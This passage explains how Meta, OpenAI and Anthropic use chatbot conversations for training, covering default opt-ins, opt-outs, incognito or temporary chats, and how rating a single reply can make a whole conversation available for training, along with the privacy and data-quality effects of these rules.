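Meta asked BlenderBot 3 users to share their conversations using a box it had already ticked. OpenAI also includes users of its consumer services by default. According to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, it may train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless the user opts out through its privacy portal or the data controls in the settings. Opting out applies to new conversations. OpenAI also excludes temporary chats, which users must select before they start. Organisations that use its models through the API share evaluation and fine-tuning data only if they choose to.

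If someone who has opted out of training taps thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, not just that reply. A woman who has opted out and discusses her divorce with ChatGPT for an hour could make the whole conversation available for training by giving one bad answer a thumbs down.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has a "Model Improvement" setting for consumers. It never uses incognito chats to improve Claude, even when the setting is on. Anthropic too stores the entire conversation when someone rates a reply. For commercial customers, its terms limit that storage to five years, and Anthropic separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it. Giving feedback also allows Anthropic to train on those customers' chats.

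These rules affect the data as well as users' privacy. Careful users who know about the exception may stop rating replies about health, money or family, where developers most need honest complaints, while users who don't know about it will keep rating them. Separating ratings from identities protects people, but it could prevent a developer from checking a user's record, which the user-based filters require.
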